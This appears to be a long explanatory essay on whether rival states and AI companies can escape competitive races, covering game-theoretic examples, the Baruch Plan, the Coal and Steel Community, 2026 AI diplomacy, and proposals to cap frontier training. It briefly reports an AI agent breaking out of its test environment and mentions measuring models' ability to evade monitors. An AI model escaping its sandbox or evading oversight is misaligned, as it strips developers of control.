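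## Could rival states and companies stop competing if their leaders wanted to?

A leader who would gladly give up some control may still be afraid to go first. A president who disarms alone leaves the country open to attack, and a company that slows down may lose its customers to one that doesn't. So competition can continue even when everyone involved would rather stop. Outsiders can't easily tell leaders who want to stop from those who just want to win, because both will blame their rivals.

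### Unable or unwilling

No world government protects states, so they arm to feel safe. Their neighbours cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence, so they arm as well, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma in 1950.

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race to build a new weapon. If neither races, the outcome is worth 10 to each of them, and if both race, it is worth 4. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Leaders with these preferences would like to stop, since they value both states holding back more than racing alone. But a state that holds back gets 0 if its rival races, so holding back is better on average only if the chance that the rival also holds back is above two thirds. Two governments that both want to stop will therefore race if each is only 60% sure that the other will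 hold back.

Inspections can help such governments even if they cannot prevent cheating. If inspectors warned the cheated state early enough for it to save part of its position, leaving it with 3 instead of 0, each side would need to be only one-third sure that the other would comply.

If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Its leaders would not want to stop, even if assured that the other side would. They would hold back only if racing carried a penalty larger than the extra 2 they hoped to gain.

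Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair or exploit them.

### When power is about to shift

A state may decide to fight even when it knows exactly what its rival wants. In a 1995 article, James Fearon asked why states go to war when they could agree in advance on whatever the war would decide, without fighting. One reason is that they bluff about their strength. Another is that nobody can force them to keep a promise, which is called the commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this problem explains more wars than Fearon had thought, including some fought over things that seem impossible to divide. Two kings who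 both want a holy city could toss a coin for it, but the loser would then have reason to fight anyway. Powell concluded that the danger of war is greatest when power shifts quickly and by more than a peaceful bargain can make up for.

Suppose countries A and B dispute an income of 100 units a year. If they fought a war, the winner would get all of the income from then on, but the damage would reduce it to 80 a year. A has a 70% chance of winning today, but B is building a weapon that will give B a 70% chance from next year. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, an income of 80 a year is worth 800 today, so fighting now is worth 560 to A and 240 to B.

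A deal that gave A 60 units a year and B 40 would be worth 600 to A and 400 to B, so both should prefer it to war. But next year fighting will be worth 560 to B, so B will then insist on at least 56 units a year. B can promise today to stay content with 40, but A cannot hold it to that. The most B can credibly offer is all of this year's income. A would then get 100 now and at most 44 a year afterwards, worth 496 in total. That is less than the 560 A would expect from fighting now, so A attacks.

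A gains more from peace if B rises more slowly, because A can collect the income for longer while it is still strong. The table assumes that B's chance of winning rises from 30% to 70% in equal yearly steps.

| Years B takes to rise | Most that peace can give A | What A expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 496 | 560 |
| 2 | 546 | 560 |
| 3 | 592 | 560 |

A would also keep the peace if a war destroyed about a quarter of the income instead of a fifth. Abundance would help only if war also destroyed the source of the new wealth, as Drexler assumes.

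A country with a growing lead in AI is in B's position. Its president may sincerely promise never to use the lead against anyone, but rivals have to consider what the country will be able to do in five years, perhaps under another president. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leading project would outweigh the rest of the world by more if progress were faster and lasted longer, and if the project could manage without outside suppliers. Forethought thinks the evidence does not rule out a rise that is very fast, sustained and concentrated.

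There are signs that AI progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how badly its raw models predict text. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If better text prediction is linked to military power, rivals may have much less time to adjust, and slowing AI down could make conflict less likely even if the same side still ended up ahead.

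### The Baruch Plan and the problem of going first

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, offered at the United Nations to place the technology under an international authority. The authority would own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material, and its inspectors could enter any country.

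Baruch asked the Soviet Union to stop its secret bomb programme, open its territory to inspectors, and accept that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs, destroy those it had and share what it knew, but only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy all existing bombs within three months after it took effect. Governments would work out controls separately, and the veto would stay.

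The order mattered because either side could break the agreement partway through. If the United States stopped partway through Baruch's plan, it would still have its bombs and would know where many Soviet mines and factories were, while the Soviet programme would have lost years. Under Gromyko's plan, the Soviet Union could secretly build a bomb after the Americans had destroyed theirs. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Stalin, who did not yet have a bomb, had even less reason to give up his programme first.

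The American report on which Baruch based his plan had partly addressed this problem. It suggested spreading the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have plants of their own. But the plan could not spread experience, so if the agreement collapsed, American scientists would still know how to build a working bomb.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further, because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Soviet scientists tested their first atomic bomb in 1949.

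A better sequence of steps might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and David Holloway, a historian of that programme, doubts that Stalin would have given it up on any terms. The Americans also exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. The proposed sequence would have made even two willing governments hesitate, but the Soviet and American governments may not have been willing.

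AI companies have since revived part of Baruch's idea. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international inspection body modelled on the one for nuclear energy. They thought stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. OpenAI has also joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog (Gizmodo, *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*). An AI watchdog's inspectors would have a harder job than Baruch's, because a thief can copy a trained model in hours, whereas a uranium plant is large and fixed in place.

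### Coal, steel and American soldiers

Five years after Baruch's speech, France and West Germany agreed to give up some control over the industries that had armed them against each other. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed this in May 1950, working from a plan by the official Jean Monnet. In April 1951 the two countries signed a treaty with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to create the European Coal and Steel Community.

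The six governments placed their coal and steel industries under shared rules but left the mines and steelworks with their owners. Tariffs on coal and steel traded between member states were to end, and a High Authority of nine officials could tax production, fine companies, and forbid subsidies and unfair pricing. The officials could not take instructions from their governments. A court could overrule them, and some of their decisions needed the consent of ministers from the member states.

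National leaders gained a lot from the European Coal and Steel Community. French steelmakers depended on coal and coke from Germany's Ruhr valley, and France had wanted to keep the Ruhr under foreign control. By 1950 the Americans and British wanted German industry to recover, so France was losing influence over a neighbour that was growing stronger. The Community gave France a permanent say in return for accepting the same rules itself. It offered Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, a way to end the Allied limit on steel production and the special authority that supervised the Ruhr, and it gave his country an equal seat only six years after the war. The historian Alan Milward argued that governments joined such bodies to strengthen their own states, and this case fits his view well.

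The United States provided security that the six could not have provided for themselves. It had promised to defend France under the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, and it kept soldiers in West Germany. In the earlier example, A attacks because nobody can stop B from exploiting its future strength. American troops could have stopped Germany from doing so, which meant France could accept German growth. American officials also pressed German industrialists to accept the break-up of the large Ruhr combines, an issue that had nearly held up the treaty among the six.

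Coal was also easier to share than atomic bombs because customs officers and customers could see whether the trade was flowing, and a government that broke the rules would have cost its partners money without threatening their survival. The same six countries also signed a treaty in 1952 to merge their armies, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. West Germany then rearmed inside NATO, under American leadership. Democracy in both countries and a common fear of the Soviet Union also helped peace between France and Germany last.

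### What governments agreed in 2026

No stronger country exists to protect China and the United States from each other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, and Axios reported that the US government then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel is modest but useful because it lets a government ask whether a cyberattack was deliberate or came from a system that its operators had lost control of.

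The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he did not describe any. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

Both governments have done more to restrict exports than to restrict themselves. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, American rules have since 19 November required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This closes one way Chinese developers rented American-designed chips abroad. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or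 more if it loses that access entirely.

In October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or app. It also reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

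Export controls let a government slow a rival it fears without relying on the rival's promises. But if the United States is pulling ahead, controls on chips increase the shift in power that China faces and give China another reason to make its own chips. Once it can, the United States will no longer be able to offer chips in exchange for restraint.

Agreements with more members require less of each one. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year.

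| Measure | What binds | Who is missing | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | No published commitment on military AI | All other countries | Whether the dialogue meets, but not how either army uses AI |
| US chip rule | US law | American companies, whose own use of chips it does not limit | Chip sales, and with more difficulty, who rents the computing power |
| China's draft controls | Advance registration for now | Chinese companies' work at home | Declared exports, but not knowledge that employees carry abroad |
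| Paris Call | No deadlines or common risk limits | The US, China, Google and Meta | Results of outside tests, held "where appropriate" |
| Guterres's framework | Nothing until countries agree on a text | Nobody can join yet | Guterres wants independent oversight |

The chip rule is the strongest measure in the table because one government can enforce it alone. A binding UN agreement would be much harder to enforce because China and the United States can each veto Security Council action against themselves. Gromyko insisted on keeping this veto power in 1946.

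### A speed limit for AI companies

Companies face a similar dilemma, but some of their leaders have been more specific about how to escape it. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He blamed commercial incentives for pushing companies towards carelessness, but also thought that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. If every company slowed down equally, the leading one would stay in front, so rivals have reason to be suspicious even if Amodei is sincere.

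In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed measuring a slowdown by having developers compare how well their models predict text. The measure is pretraining loss, a model's average error during pretraining, when it first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. Perplexity expresses the same error in another form. He published OpenAI's figures, although he knew they would show competitors where it stood. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his main proposal, which is for developers to commit to "common limits" and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. He also hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until shared standards exist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

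On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want companies to keep competing within these shared limits because, they said, competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

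Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for doing well. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index by the research group Epoch AI.

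| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training in ways that worsened its loss without weakening the model. His third is that companies would respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to make AI behave in ways people did not intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his reply, adds that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

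Comparing companies' figures is also tricky because models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split words into more of them than OpenAI's do. If one model divides a sentence into 10 tokens and another into 15, the second can have a lower average error per token without predicting the sentence any better. OpenAI employees answered that companies could easily adjust for this. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on the post, raised the more serious difficulty that companies that stopped at a limit would still discover better training methods, so progress could jump once someone crossed the limit or stole the methods. He would prefer to cap the computing power companies use.

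The first limit could matter soon. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Getting from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.7 would take eight years at the rate of 2022 to early 2026, but about 14 months at the rate since then.

According to Faisal, Kaplan wants companies to track three things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within each company would check the figures. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

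Rivals can struggle to get the evidence they need to trust each other. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would want that evidence. Counting chips from outside is not a reliable alternative. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far below outside estimates.

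Neither company's proposal is binding yet, and both companies are American. A limit that left out Google or the leading Chinese developers could let them overtake the companies that accepted it. American antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so even willing companies might need the government's permission. Amodei now wants legislation and sets out principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A law could penalize companies that don't comply, at least those within reach of American courts.

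OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down a little on their own. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models because an AI agent had broken out of its test environment. Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In late November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks. It also already applies a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh. So leaders who want to stop can do so for a few weeks. None of these delays was long enough to show what either company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

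### Threats of sabotage or verified defence

Some strategists would rely on deterrence rather than promises. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that voluntary pauses by companies cannot stop governments from racing. Governments put their own security first and watch their strength relative to others. But a state that saw a rival trying to dominate everyone with AI could sabotage the project, first by hacking its training runs and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. If each side expects this, neither will try to dominate. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

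In the example of A and B, sabotage destroys much less than war, so A has more reason to attack. But if B expects an attack, it may decide not to build the weapon, or to build it slowly enough for A to tolerate. The outcome depends on whether A can see how close B is to having the weapon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend openness about data centres for this reason. They also recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and putting data centres far from cities. Openness would reveal less if, as Anthropic's figures suggest, developers can build leading models with much less computing power than outsiders expect.

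Leaders do not always act on their fear of a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries have not fought a major war since. A rival with nuclear weapons might still retaliate against sabotage, and a government that believed AI would soon give its enemy complete control might not show the same restraint.

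Drexler hopes to remove the threat instead of balancing it. In his AI Prospects essays, he argues that advanced AI could let rivals design and build defences on a scale that is unaffordable today, and let each side verify that the other's systems are only defensive. For example, a short-range interceptor fixed to the ground cannot be used to invade another country. AI inspectors might also confirm that a site held no forbidden weapons without revealing anything else about it. Such inspections could have answered some of Stalin's objections to foreign inspectors, and might let METR show a rival what the rival needs to know without revealing Anthropic's methods.

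Defences can be frightening too. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes among its possible superweapons a missile defence that would leave an enemy unable to strike back. A country behind such a shield could attack without fear of retaliation, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Drexler's proposal would therefore require both sides to build their shields at about the same pace, and to trust the inspectors before the shields were finished. The factories that made the shields might also be able to switch quickly to making missiles. His proposal looks more promising for defences that threaten nobody, such as secure software and protection against pandemics, than for missile shields.

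### Would a leading country still want rules?

A country far ahead in AI might lose interest in agreements altogether. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), a forum post, argues that if AI made one country overwhelmingly productive, other countries would lose influence, much like workers whom AI has replaced. The post argues that those countries' comparative advantages would erode, so the leading country would gain less from trade and have less reason to maintain international rules.

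A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its rivals would. It can keep this advantage even if a rival is better at making everything. Suppose a leading country can make either 1,000 machines or 1,000 tonnes of grain a year, while a poorer country can make either 1 machine or 10 tonnes. If the poorer country trades its 10 tonnes for 5 machines, it gets five times as many machines as it could have made. The leading country would have had to give up 10 machines to grow that grain itself, so it comes out 5 machines ahead.

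But those 5 machines are only 0.5% of what the leader can make, while the trade is worth a great deal to the poorer country, so the leader could threaten to end it over any disagreement. The post's conclusion can therefore hold even though comparative advantage still applies. It would be weaker if other countries controlled something the leader could not do without, as Taiwan does now with advanced chips and the Netherlands with the machines that make them.

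The United States after the Second World War is a partial counterexample. It made about half of the world's manufactured goods, yet it helped write the rules for world trade, gave Western Europe billions of dollars and promised to defend it. It did this partly because it feared the Soviet Union and wanted strong allies. A country whose AI could replace its allies' soldiers and factories would need those allies less.

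## Would a less divided world be safer?

A country with a large enough lead in AI could end the rivalry between states by taking control of all of them. Forethought suggests that the first project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might disarm other armies without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then be a world government in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as all humankind united under one political authority. States could also create one by agreement. Either way, wars between countries would end, but people would have no other country to turn to if the government mistreated them.

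### Checks from outside and inside

The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that separate states were better than one superpower, even though he thought their separateness was a state of war. He expected laws to weaken as a government's territory grew, until a "soulless despotism" collapsed into anarchy. He wrote that a world republic was right in theory but that states would refuse to join one, so he proposed a league whose members would keep their independence and stop fighting each other.

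Modern communications have made it much easier to govern distant places. But Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), finds two further reasons in Kant's work to fear that a world state would become despotic. People lose interest in politics that seems remote from their lives, so its rulers would face less criticism. They would also have no rival states. Kant had written that only the danger of war still moderated despotism, because a state needs wealth to be powerful and people produce wealth only if they have some freedom. AI-run industry could weaken this restraint even among rival states, by making a ruler rich without free citizens.

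Pauline Kleingeld, whose *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) discusses the same passages, thinks Kant feared only a world state created by force. Fang replies that Kant believed most states had begun in violence and could still reform themselves.

James Madison wanted rivalry inside a single government. In *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US constitution, he argued that each branch needs both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Judges who want to protect their own authority have a reason to resist the president, even if they are no more virtuous. Madison also warned that judges whose pay depended on the legislature would be independent in name only. A court that had to use the president's AI to review the president's orders would have a similar weakness. Hadshar told Qureshi that several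 branches of government should have access to the best systems. Madison's method works less well when one party controls every branch, because politicians may care more about their party than about their office.

People can also escape a bad government by leaving. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that emigrants can choose which laws to live under, whereas a single vote almost never decides an election. But emigration helps only people whom another country will admit. In 1939, Cuba, the United States and Canada refused to admit most of the more than 900 passengers on the St. Louis, a ship carrying Jewish refugees from Germany.

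### Could AI make one regime permanent?

Dictators die, and their successors may not share their aims. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states cannot easily solve this problem while they have freer rivals. They must let future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, and what those leaders learn may weaken their loyalty. Gorbachev, who travelled in Western Europe before he led the Soviet Union, is a plausible example. A world state would have no rivals to keep up with, so Caplan considered movement towards world government the main political danger.

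Technology could remove other threats to a regime. Somin, drawing on Caplan, mentions longer lives for rulers and better ways to test successors for loyalty. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* adds that new inventions have often disrupted existing powers, and that this would stop once people had invented every major technology. Advanced AI could also predict events so well that rulers would seldom lose power by mistake. If Treisman is right that most democratisations happened because rulers made mistakes while trying to keep power, this would remove the most common route from dictatorship to democracy.

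These possibilities require a ruler whose control of AI never fails. *Stable totalitarianism* acknowledges that no totalitarian state has come close to lasting control of the world, and considers such control less likely than some other global catastrophes.

Even a small yearly risk adds up. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Its risk over a century would be 63%, not the 37% Somin gives, which is its chance of staying democratic. If ten democracies each ran the same risk, about six would probably become dictatorships. But if their risks were independent, the chance of all ten doing so would be only about 1%. The real figure would be higher, because dictatorships can conquer or influence their neighbours.

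### Would invention slow down?

The economic historians Joel Mokyr and Walter Scheidel have argued that political division helped Europe to industrialise first, because no ruler could suppress an idea across the whole continent. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's work, a publisher in the Dutch Republic printed his last major book in 1638. Columbus failed to persuade Portugal to pay for his voyage, so he went to Spain. In China, by contrast, a single government ended the great ocean voyages of the early fifteenth century, and nobody else could continue them.

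Division was not enough by itself. Mokyr also stresses the network of scholars who exchanged letters and books across Europe's borders. India was divided for much of its history but did not industrialise first. Europe's rivalries also led to wars that killed millions.

If AI did the research, a world state might not run short of ideas, because it could pursue thousands of approaches at once. But the AIs could not flee to a more tolerant country, and one authority could stop a line of research everywhere, such as work on evading surveillance. Rivals also give rulers a reason to use inventions they dislike, as Russia's rulers found after the Crimean War. Somin adds that governments learn from policies that have worked elsewhere. AI could simulate a new policy, but people's reactions might be hard to predict until some country tried it. Competition would therefore probably matter less for making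 discoveries than for getting rulers to allow their use.

### The dangers of staying divided

Separate states protect against a failure that stays within one country, but much less against a disaster that any one of them could cause for everybody, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus. The table assumes each state has a 0.1% chance of causing such a disaster in any year and compares this with Somin's example, again treating each state's risk as independent.

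| Outcome within a century | One world state | Ten separate states |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting dictatorship everywhere, at 1% a year per state | 63% | 1% |
| Global catastrophe, at 0.1% a year per state | 10% | 63% |

Nobody knows the true risks, so these figures cannot show which world would be safer. A world state would have no foreign enemies to arm against, which might lower its risk of catastrophe, but it could still have a civil war fought with the same weapons.

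Trying to unite the world could also cause the war that unity was meant to prevent. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once thought nuclear weapons had made world government so urgent that the West should fight the Soviet Union to get it. Forethought worries that countries shut out of the leading AI project might steal its models, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

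Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to run the project, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It would not include every country, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But the excluded countries would have the most to fear, so Forethought wants them to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty.

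Rival states may also leave shared problems unsolved, because each hopes the others will solve them. Somin thinks a few major powers can usually deal with this by agreement, and points to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which greatly reduced the pollution that damages the ozone layer. That was a relatively easy case, since companies could replace the harmful chemicals at modest cost. The same powers produce most greenhouse gases, but after decades of talks they have not cut those emissions nearly as quickly.

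### Who would pay for what everyone wants?

People may also fail to pay for goals they all share on moral grounds. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that many people want to exist even if they gain nothing personally, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In its example, 10 billion people live in a world with $100 trillion to spend. They can buy basics such as food and shelter, personal projects that only they value, such as simulated copies of themselves, or something that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Each person's satisfaction is

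√*b* + 0.025*p* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*s*

where *b* and *p* are the dollars that person spends on basics and personal projects, and *s* is the total that everyone spends on shared goals.

| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Personal projects | Shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruler | $400 | Almost all | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners who cannot coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
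| 10 billion equal owners who can coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Because of the square root, each extra dollar spent on basics adds less than the one before. After $400, a person gains more by spending on personal projects. A dollar spent on these projects is worth 5 billion times as much to its owner as a dollar spent on shared goals, so neither a single ruler nor an owner acting alone pays for shared goals.

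But if all 10 billion owners agree to contribute equally, each dollar a person gives up sends $10 billion to shared goals. That adds 0.05 to the person's satisfaction, twice as much as spending the dollar on personal projects would. Each owner therefore keeps only $100 for basics and contributes $9,900, and everyone's satisfaction rises from 260 to 505.

But a person who kept their $10,000 while everyone else paid would reach about 755. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can overcome the temptation to let others pay. It considers a contract among 100 million people that takes effect only if 90% sign. If it took effect, each signer would pay $1 and everybody would get benefits worth $900, yet the contract would have only a 0.001% chance of getting enough signatures. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a fairly small number of them,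 that can tax people to fund the goals they vote for.

The result depends on how much people value shared goals relative to personal projects. With the figures above, even 4 billion coordinated owners would spend nothing on shared goals. If people valued personal projects only a thousand times as much as shared goals, slightly more than a thousand coordinated owners would be enough to fund them. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand quite plausible, and at those ratios a well-organised oligarchy could fund shared goals without giving anyone else a say.

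With other preferences, spreading wealth can reduce spending on shared goals. Suppose 20 people share 100 units, each wants exactly 1 unit for personal use before anything else, and cooperation is not valuable enough to change that. Together they spend 80 units on shared goals, while a single ruler with the same preferences would spend 99. If people always give a fixed share of their income, as Forethought thinks many do today, neither equality nor coordination changes the total. Even the selfish ruler in the table might fund shared goals if he thought similar beings elsewhere in the universe would choose as he did, but few rulers are likely to reason this way.

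People might also agree on something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. And their agreements might follow existing divisions. Someone who valued their nation's good 100 times as much as humanity's would gain more from an agreement with a billion compatriots than from one with all 10 billion people.

### A balance between state and society

A government that can tax everyone can also oppress them. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" to describe the balance that liberty requires. The state must be strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society must be strong enough to resist the state. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot protect people.

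AI could strengthen a state's control over its people or weaken it. Bullock and colleagues describe how AI could monitor every security camera and punish offences that police now overlook. In 2022, Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly past stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Software makes each such offence visible to regulators, and AI surveillance could make people's offences just as visible. But if criminals, companies and private citizens got powerful AI before governments did, they could hide money, manipulate elections or organise insurgencies that the state could not stop.

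Weakening the state does not necessarily make people freer. According to *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), the corridor widens when state and society grow strong together. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "Red Queen" effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains it to mean that society's constraints must develop as fast as the state's power to coerce. AI could make that difficult, because a government can buy a surveillance system in months, while a trade union or a trusted newspaper takes years to build. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists independent courts, regulators and competitive markets among the institutions that help keep a country in the corridor.

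### Ending a fight without merging the rivals

These arguments for separate centres of power do not depend on violence or exclusion. Kant wanted many states and no wars between them. He contrasted the peace of despotism, "the graveyard of freedom", with a peace that rests on lively competition between equals. A useful test for any structure that divides people is whether they could end the violence or exclusion and still have somebody else to turn to.

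Cultures pass easily. Zambia's Chewas and Tumbukas kept their own dances and marriage customs without becoming political enemies, so nobody had to merge them.

Political parties can stop fighting and still compete for votes, but a peace between them can shut out everyone else. In 1958, after years of bloodshed, Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives agreed to take turns in the presidency and split public offices equally. The arrangement lasted until 1974 and largely stopped the violence between the two parties, but it excluded other parties from office, and some of the people it excluded joined guerrilla groups.

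AI companies could accept common limits on dangerous training and still compete for customers. Merging the companies would also end the race, but a customer who disliked the merged company's terms would have no other supplier, and an engineer who objected to its plans could not join a rival.

A border marks where a government's authority ends, and it can also keep people out. Most European Union countries have largely given up passport checks between them while keeping their own parliaments, courts and taxes. Open borders between separate governments make it easier to leave a bad one, whereas merging the governments would remove the alternatives.

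Armies are the hardest case because separate armies make war possible, but nobody could stop a single world army if its commander turned against the public. Countries can reduce both dangers by keeping separate armies but shrinking them until none can conquer another. But if robot factories could rebuild an army within weeks, each country would need to know what the others' factories were making.

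## What could persuade elites to share power and hold them to it?

Leaders need a reason to accept limits on their armies, companies or fortunes, and later a reason to keep their word. A payment may win their agreement, but once they have the money they can still break the deal. Governments have bought out or reassured elites several times, with mixed results. Many proposals for advanced AI devote much more space to dividing the gains than to stopping AI's owners from taking them back.

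### Buying out slave owners and samurai

In 1833 the British parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire and to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of what the government spent in a year. The owners had many allies in parliament, who bargained the government up from its first offer, a loan of £15 million. But the owners' position was weakening. As many as 60,000 enslaved people had joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the 1832 Reform Act had abolished many of their allies' seats in parliament. Officials valued the enslaved people at about £45 million, so the owners accepted less than half of that in cash.

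They got much of the rest in labour. The act made most of the roughly 800,000 people it freed keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay, for up to six years. Protests ended the scheme in 1838. The freed people received no compensation. British consumers bore much of the cost, because most government revenue came from taxes on goods such as tea and sugar. The Treasury finished repaying the debt only in 2015. The act also left out the territories of the East India Company. In Jamaica and Barbados, planters kept control of the colonial assemblies even after they could no longer own people.

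Owners who expect to keep what they have may refuse to sell. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to slave states that had stayed in the Union if they abolished slavery gradually. Most of their congressmen turned him down. Slavery ended in all of those states by the end of 1865, and most owners were not compensated.

Samurai from a few western domains overthrew Japan's military ruler, the shogun, in 1868, then compensated members of their own class for giving up power. The new government first persuaded about 270 regional lords to hand their domains to the emperor and stay on as governors. In 1871, after gathering several thousand troops in Tokyo, it abolished the domains. The lords lost their governorships, but each kept a tenth of his domain's revenue as private income, and the government took over his debts.

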